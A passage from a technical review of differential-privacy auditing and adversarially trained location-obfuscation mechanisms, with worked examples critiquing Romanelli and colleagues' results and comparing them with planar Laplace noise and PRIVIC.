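2. Train a nearest-neighbour classifier to make the trade-off at that point. The auditor replaces some outputs from one dataset with a blank, so that an ordinary classifier learns to treat the two errors unequally.
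3. Measure the classifier's two error rates on new runs, draw a square around them to allow for uncertainty, and report a violation only if the whole square is below the claimed curve.

Like the copies in Romanelli and Palamidessi's method, the blanks alter the training data to reflect what matters to the adversary.

Askin and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the probability of a false alarm is at most a level the auditor chooses. They also prove that the probability of detecting a real violation between the two datasets approaches 1, under some conditions on the output distributions and the trade-off curve. The number of samples needed depends on the mechanism, so the result doesn't conflict with the No Free Lunch theorem.

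They tested the auditor on small datasets of ten numbers. One mechanism added normally distributed noise to the sum. A false claim overstated its privacy, implying that an adversary who makes both errors equally often has an error rate of at least 40%, when the true minimum is 31%. The auditor detected this with 10 million training samples. It needed 100 million to detect a false claim about a simple version of DP-SGD, a method that trains machine-learning models with noisy updates. It reported no violation when the claims were true.

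These numbers are large mainly because the square has to allow for the classifier's shortfall, and that allowance is at least 48 times the one for sampling error. But an auditor doesn't need a nearly optimal classifier to refute a claim. Any classifier's error rates lie on or above the true curve, so if those rates are below the claimed curve, the claim is false. Distinguishing an error rate of 31% from one of 40% takes only a few hundred test runs.

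Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy*. Their auditor also sets the number of samples during the audit. It builds a classifier from a small initial sample, then keeps running the mechanism until the measured error rates are far enough below the claimed curve. In the black-box version, the classifier uses smoothed estimates of the output distributions instead of nearest neighbours.

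An auditor who checks repeatedly has more chances to raise a false alarm. In a simulation by Kutta and colleagues, an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated after every observation, gave a false alarm within 200 observations in about 24% of cases. So they use a wider margin, based on how far a random process can wander over unlimited time. For a fixed classifier with error rates exactly on the claimed curve, the probability of ever raising a false alarm approaches the chosen level as the initial sample grows. If the error rates are below the curve, the auditor is certain to detect the violation eventually.

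The sequential auditor often detected violations after a few hundred samples. Kutta and colleagues also compared it with a sequential auditor by González and colleagues on faulty mechanisms from the latter's own tests:

| Faulty mechanism | Claimed $\varepsilon$ | Average samples, Kutta and colleagues | Average samples, González and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.01 | 61 | 264 |
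| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 72 | 562 |
| Laplace noise | 0.01 | 81 | 331 |
| Laplace noise | 0.1 | 115 | 920 |

The two auditors test different definitions of privacy, so the comparison applies only to these mechanisms and settings.

Both f-DP auditors rely on the same connection between privacy and classification error as F-BLEAU, but neither paper cites F-BLEAU or Romanelli and Palamidessi's paper. Askin and colleagues instead extend Eureka, a 2024 framework by Lu and colleagues that expresses $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ in terms of the Bayes error. The similarity is therefore not evidence that Palamidessi's work influenced these auditors.

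### Audits of trained models

Kutta and colleagues also audited an image classifier they had trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They inserted 10,000 canaries, artificial signals whose traces an auditor can look for, and recorded how strongly each showed up in the noisy updates. The audit needed only one training run, but it wasn't black-box because it used measurements from inside the training process.

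Each privacy claim is a number $\mu$. It states that telling neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means differ by $\mu$. A smaller $\mu$ therefore means more privacy. The theoretical guarantee for the training run was $\mu = 1.4$. In 250 audits on resampled canary scores, the auditor never rejected a claim of 1.4. It rejected a claim of 1.2 in about 35% of audits. It rejected a claim of 1.1 in more than 99%, using fewer than 3,000 scores on average.

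The audit is therefore strong evidence against a claim of 1.1, but it leaves the range from 1.2 to 1.4 unclear. The theoretical guarantee may be pessimistic, or different canaries may reveal more. All 250 audits also used scores from the same training run, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the model were retrained.

Proving an upper limit on leakage requires knowledge of the mechanism. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) derives such a limit for DP-SGD by treating the data processing and the noise added afterward as separate steps. If the processing can produce every input that the noise step accepts, the Bayes capacity of the noise step equals that of the whole algorithm. The limit therefore covers undiscovered attacks too. However, it assumes that the software adds the noise correctly. A sampling audit can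 reveal some of the coding errors that break this assumption.

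## How to train an obfuscation mechanism against an adversary

The kind of classifier that measures a leak can also help design noise that reduces it. Romanelli and colleagues applied this idea to location services. The secret, $X$, is the user's identity, $W$ is the true location, and the observable, $Z$, is the location the phone reports. An obfuscation mechanism is a random rule that turns $W$ into $Z$. It should make the user as hard as possible to identify while keeping the average distance between true and reported locations below a limit, $L$.

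In principle, linear programming can find the best mechanism exactly. The analyst divides the map into cells and uses one variable for each pair of cells, the probability of reporting cell $z$ when the user is in cell $w$. A 50 by 50 grid needs 6.25 million variables, which is already near the limit of modern solvers. A 260 by 260 grid needs about 4.5 billion, and Romanelli and colleagues couldn't launch the program at that size, so they trained two neural networks instead.

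### The training loop

The generator takes a true location and a random number, and outputs a reported location. Without the random number, it would always give the same report for the same place. The classifier takes the report and gives a probability for each user. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Teach the generator to imitate a standard, widely spread kind of noise.
2. Use the generator to obfuscate the training locations.
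3. Train a new classifier from scratch to identify users from the reports, using cross-entropy as the loss.
4. Hold the classifier fixed and adjust the generator to reduce its own loss.
5. Discard the classifier and return to step 2, until new classifiers stop getting less accurate.

The only reason to start with a new classifier each time is speed. Once the generator has changed, the old classifier gets many predictions wrong, and retraining it takes longer than training a new one.

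If $D$ is the average displacement and $\hat X$ is the predicted user, the generator's loss is

$$\alpha \ln\left(1 + e^{D-L}\right) + \beta\, I(X;\hat X)$$

The first term penalises exceeding the limit. With distances in metres, it is close to zero when $D$ is well below $L$ and rises by about one for each metre above $L$. The second term is the mutual information between the true and predicted user. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two terms. With four users, mutual information is at most 2 bits, so at the weights in the first experiment ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$), the penalty for exceeding the limit by more than a few metres outweighs any possible reduction in mutual information.

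To calculate the mutual information, the software averages the classifier's probabilities over a batch of reports, separately for each true user, to make a table of true users against predicted users. The mutual information calculated from this table changes smoothly with the generator's weights, so it has a usable derivative. The method suits small groups of users, because the table has 16 entries for four users but a million for 1,000, and the batches in the synthetic experiments contained only 128 or 512 locations.

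### Why cross-entropy can fail

Training the generator to maximise the classifier's cross-entropy, which might seem simpler, can lead to an endless cycle. Suppose Alice is always at $a$ and Bob is always at $b$, and the generator at first reports their true locations. The classifier learns that $a$ means Alice and $b$ means Bob. The generator can then make every prediction wrong by swapping the two locations. The next classifier learns the new labels, and the generator swaps them back. Reporting $a$ for both would protect them, but it gives the current classifier a lower cross-entropy than swapping does.

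Mutual information removes the reward for swapping. If a classifier always mistakes each of two people for the other, its answers reveal who they are as fully as if it were always right, so the mutual information remains 1 bit. It falls to zero if both people report $a$.

Romanelli and colleagues saw this failure in their experiments. With cross-entropy, the generator moved each user's reports to a different area, and every new classifier then identified all the users correctly. But *Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy* (2017) describes an earlier method of this kind that used cross-entropy and learned mechanisms that matched the theoretical optimum in two simple statistical models.

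Mutual information doesn't prevent every evasion either. Against a fixed classifier, the generator can reduce it without making the reports less informative, although Romanelli and colleagues argue otherwise. Suppose the classifier also labels a third place, $c$, as Alice. The generator can then report $a$ for Alice and $c$ for Bob. The prediction is always Alice, so the mutual information is zero, but the reports still identify both people. The next classifier will detect this, so a low loss is evidence of privacy only if a newly trained classifier also fails.

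### Two mechanisms with the same Bayes error

Suppose Alice and Bob are equally likely to send a report, their locations are 100 metres apart, and the limit is 40 metres. Two mechanisms use the whole allowance:

| Mechanism | Bayes error | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Swap either location with probability 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.029 bits |
| Always report $b$ for Bob; report $a$ for Alice with probability 0.2, otherwise $b$ | 0.4 | 0.108 bits |

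The adversary is equally likely to guess wrong under both mechanisms. But under the second, a report of $a$ identifies Alice with certainty, while under the first, no report makes either person more than 60% likely. As with the patient's test, mutual information reflects changes in belief that don't affect Bayes error, so the first mechanism is better by that measure.

Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2017), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, give a more extreme example, the coin mechanism. It flips a weighted coin and reports either the true location or a fixed central one. No mechanism with the same average displacement gives the adversary a larger average error in distance. Yet reporting the true location exposes the user completely, and reporting the central one usually makes the service useless. Oya and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring the adversary's remaining uncertainty.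 Romanelli and colleagues follow this advice by training on mutual information and testing with Bayes error.

### Whether the result is optimal

For a fixed classifier, the generator's loss is convex in the mechanism's probabilities, so any local minimum is also a global one. But training adjusts the network's weights, and the loss isn't convex in those. Romanelli and colleagues acknowledge that a network can represent only some kinds of noise and that training may end at suboptimal weights.

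The theory also contains a mistake. Proposition 5 is supposed to justify training the classifier with cross-entropy when the generator's loss is mutual information. A perfectly trained cross-entropy classifier gives the true probability of each user for every report. According to the proposition, the generator that minimises mutual information against this classifier is also the best one against a classifier trained to maximise mutual information.

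The proof treats the uncertainty about the user given the *prediction* as if it were the uncertainty given the *report*, where the prediction is a random draw from the classifier's probabilities. A fair binary secret shows that these can rank mechanisms differently:

| Mechanism | Uncertainty given the prediction | Uncertainty given the report |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the secret with probability 0.2 | 0.904 bits | 0.722 bits |
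| Erase the secret with probability 0.7 | 0.934 bits | 0.700 bits |

The prediction matches the secret with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$ under flipping and $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$ under erasing. Erasing therefore hides more from someone who sees only the prediction, but flipping hides more from someone who sees the report.

The proposition's two objectives can also favour different mechanisms. If the probability of flipping is 0.25, the mutual information against the cross-entropy classifier is 0.046 bits for flipping and 0.066 bits for erasing. Against the classifier that maximises mutual information, it is 0.189 bits for flipping and 0.169 bits for erasing. A generator minimising mutual information would therefore choose flipping against the first classifier and erasing against the second.

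The method still has some theoretical support. If the mutual information against a perfect cross-entropy classifier is zero, no report changes the users' probabilities, so no adversary learns anything. By Proposition 6, which is also correct, a classifier that has the true probabilities and picks the most probable user achieves the Bayes error. A well-trained new classifier is therefore a fair test of any mechanism, even if the generator's training didn't reach an optimum.

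### Comparison with planar Laplace noise

Romanelli and colleagues compared their mechanism with planar Laplace noise, which Palamidessi and others proposed in *Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012). This noise moves a location in a random direction, and the probability density of reporting $z$ from $w$ is

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\pi}\, e^{-\varepsilon\, d(w,z)}$$

where $d$ is distance. The average displacement is $2/\varepsilon$. The noise satisfies geo-indistinguishability, a version of differential privacy for locations, which requires that the probability of any report differ between two true locations by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon d}$. In the first experiment, $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 2/100$ per metre, so the factor is at most 2 for places 100 metres apart and 8 for places 300 metres apart. This holds whatever the adversary already knows.

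Two experiments used artificial data for four users, each of whom stayed within about 45 metres of a different corner of a 300-metre square in Paris. The other two used Gowalla check-ins from six users in Paris. The table gives the Bayes errors on test data with a 260 by 260 grid, and the optimum as Romanelli and colleagues report it:

| Data | Limit | Laplace | Learned | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
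| Artificial | 270 m | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Artificial | 173 m | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Gowalla | 1,150 m | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Gowalla | 518 m | 0.28 | 0.38 | Unknown |

With the looser limits, the mechanism can send everyone's reports to nearly the same place. In the first experiment it learned to do this after about 149 rounds, which left the adversary guessing among four users. It displaced locations by an average of 219 metres, compared with 298 metres for the Laplace noise.

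**The optimum of 0.50 is too low.** Romanelli and colleagues arrive at it by reasoning that a limit of 173 metres lets the mechanism mix the four users only in pairs. A version of the coin mechanism has a higher Bayes error within the same limit. The centre of the square is about 213 metres from the users on average, so the mechanism can report the centre with probability 0.81 and the true location otherwise. The adversary is wrong three-quarters of the time when the report is the centre, which gives a Bayes error of 0.81 × 0.75, or about 0.61. The learned mechanism's 0.42 is much further from 0.61 than from 0.50. However, the coin mechanism identifies the user in the remaining 19% of reports, so a user might reasonably prefer noise with a lower Bayes error.

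Linear programming could also have provided a benchmark for the last experiment. The analyst can leave out the variables for any cell that no user visits, because they affect neither the average displacement nor the Bayes error. The 492 training locations occupy at most 492 cells, so with reports restricted to a 65 by 65 grid, the program would have about 2.1 million variables, fewer than the 50 by 50 program. The solution would show how much privacy was achievable, although it would cover only the training locations, whereas the network can obfuscate any location.

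### How much the Gowalla results show

The Gowalla test is small, and its data are cleaner than usual. Romanelli and colleagues chose the six users with the most check-ins in the area and selected locations so that the users overlapped less. Each user had 82 locations for training and validation and 20 for testing. Generating 500 noisy versions of each test location reduces the randomness from the noise but adds no new places. If each of the 120 test locations counts as one trial, an error rate near 0.4 has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way.

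The grid also exaggerates the advantage over Laplace noise. Romanelli and colleagues estimate the Bayes error by counting each user's reports in each cell. But they make and score the adversary's guesses on the same reports, so a report that is alone in its cell counts as a correct identification. This makes widely scattered noise look less private than it is. In the third experiment, the estimated Bayes error for Laplace noise on the finest grid rises from 0.01 with 10 noisy versions of each location to 0.33 with 500, and is still rising. The learned mechanism concentrates its reports, so its estimated error stays near 0.80.

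On a 65 by 65 grid with 500 versions, the estimate is 0.53 for the Laplace mechanism and 0.82 for the learned one, which reduces the gap from 0.47 to 0.29. In the fourth experiment, the same change reduces the gap from 0.10 to 0.07. The learned noise still appears better at hiding these users, but only modestly under the stricter limit. A classifier tested on separate reports, as in the leakage-estimation method, would be a useful independent check.

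Romanelli and colleagues also caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Laplace noise satisfies geo-indistinguishability and their learned mechanism doesn't. Their mechanism is trained on users' data to hide the users' identities on average, while the Laplace noise uses no such data and limits what a report reveals about any location.

### Stronger adversaries and worst-case guarantees

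All the Bayes errors above are for an adversary who sees one report. If Alice and Bob swap locations with probability 0.4 and an adversary knows that 25 independent reports came from the same person at the same place, guessing by majority reduces the error from 40% to about 15%. Geo-indistinguishability also weakens as a person sends more reports.

Zhang, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Utility Trades in Crowdsourced Signal Map Obfuscation*, tested a similar adversarial method on phone-signal measurements. Their privacy score adds the adversary's error rate in identifying users to its average error in locating them, on a normalised scale. At equal utility, the learned noise scored 0.95 against an adversary trained on its output, compared with 0.13 for Gaussian noise. The learned noise scored at least 0.88 against four other adversaries. Adversaries that used sequences of reports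 did better, unless the noise generator also trained on sequences.

Other learned defences have given weaker protection against new attackers. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) examined networks trained to recognise one thing in an image while hiding another from an adversary. In one test, the network had to tell indoor from outdoor scenes without revealing the exact type of scene. A new attacker identified the type 31% of the time without the defence and 13% with it, but a stronger attack raised the second figure to 20%. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time. These networks didn't add noise to locations, so the results don't apply directly to Romanelli and colleagues' mechanism, but they show why a defence should be tested against attackers that played no part in its training.

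Romanelli and colleagues planned to extend their method to worst-case guarantees, starting with a variant of differential privacy. Later researchers have combined such guarantees with knowledge of the data, but without adversarial networks. Biswas and Palamidessi (2022), in *PRIVIC*, use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeats two steps:

1. Set the probability of reporting $z$ from $w$ in proportion to $q(z)\,e^{-\beta d(w,z)}$, where $q(z)$ is how often users report $z$ overall and $\beta$ controls the amount of noise.
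2. Recalculate $q$ from the new probabilities.

The resulting mechanism has the lowest mutual information between true and reported locations of any mechanism with the same average displacement. Oya and colleagues proved that it also satisfies geo-indistinguishability with $\varepsilon = 2\beta$. Because the algorithm favours places that many users report, it moves the reported location of someone in an isolated spot towards a crowd. Laplace noise might instead report an empty area nearby, which would make that person identifiable. However, the algorithm protects identity only indirectly, by hiding the location, and Biswas and Palamidessi tested it on small grids of 16 by 12 and 24 by 17 cells. It also needs the distribution of true locations, which PRIVIC estimates from successive rounds of noisy reports. Users who falsely claim to be in an isolated spot can distort this estimate and weaken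 the protection of someone who is really there.

Linear programming has also become more practical for worst-case guarantees. *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) uses it to minimise utility loss under geo-indistinguishability, with an approximation that reduces the number of constraints. *Time-Efficient Locally Relevant Geo-Location Privacy Protection* (2024) makes the problem smaller still by including only the locations relevant to each user.

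Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions*, limit the leakage of every output, not just the average leakage. They estimate the data distribution from samples, design a mechanism for the estimate, and calculate how much worse the leakage could be if the estimate is wrong. The limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, for a given margin of error. The method works for discrete data, and finding the best mechanism is a convex problem, so it avoids the uncertainty about whether a neural network has found the optimum.
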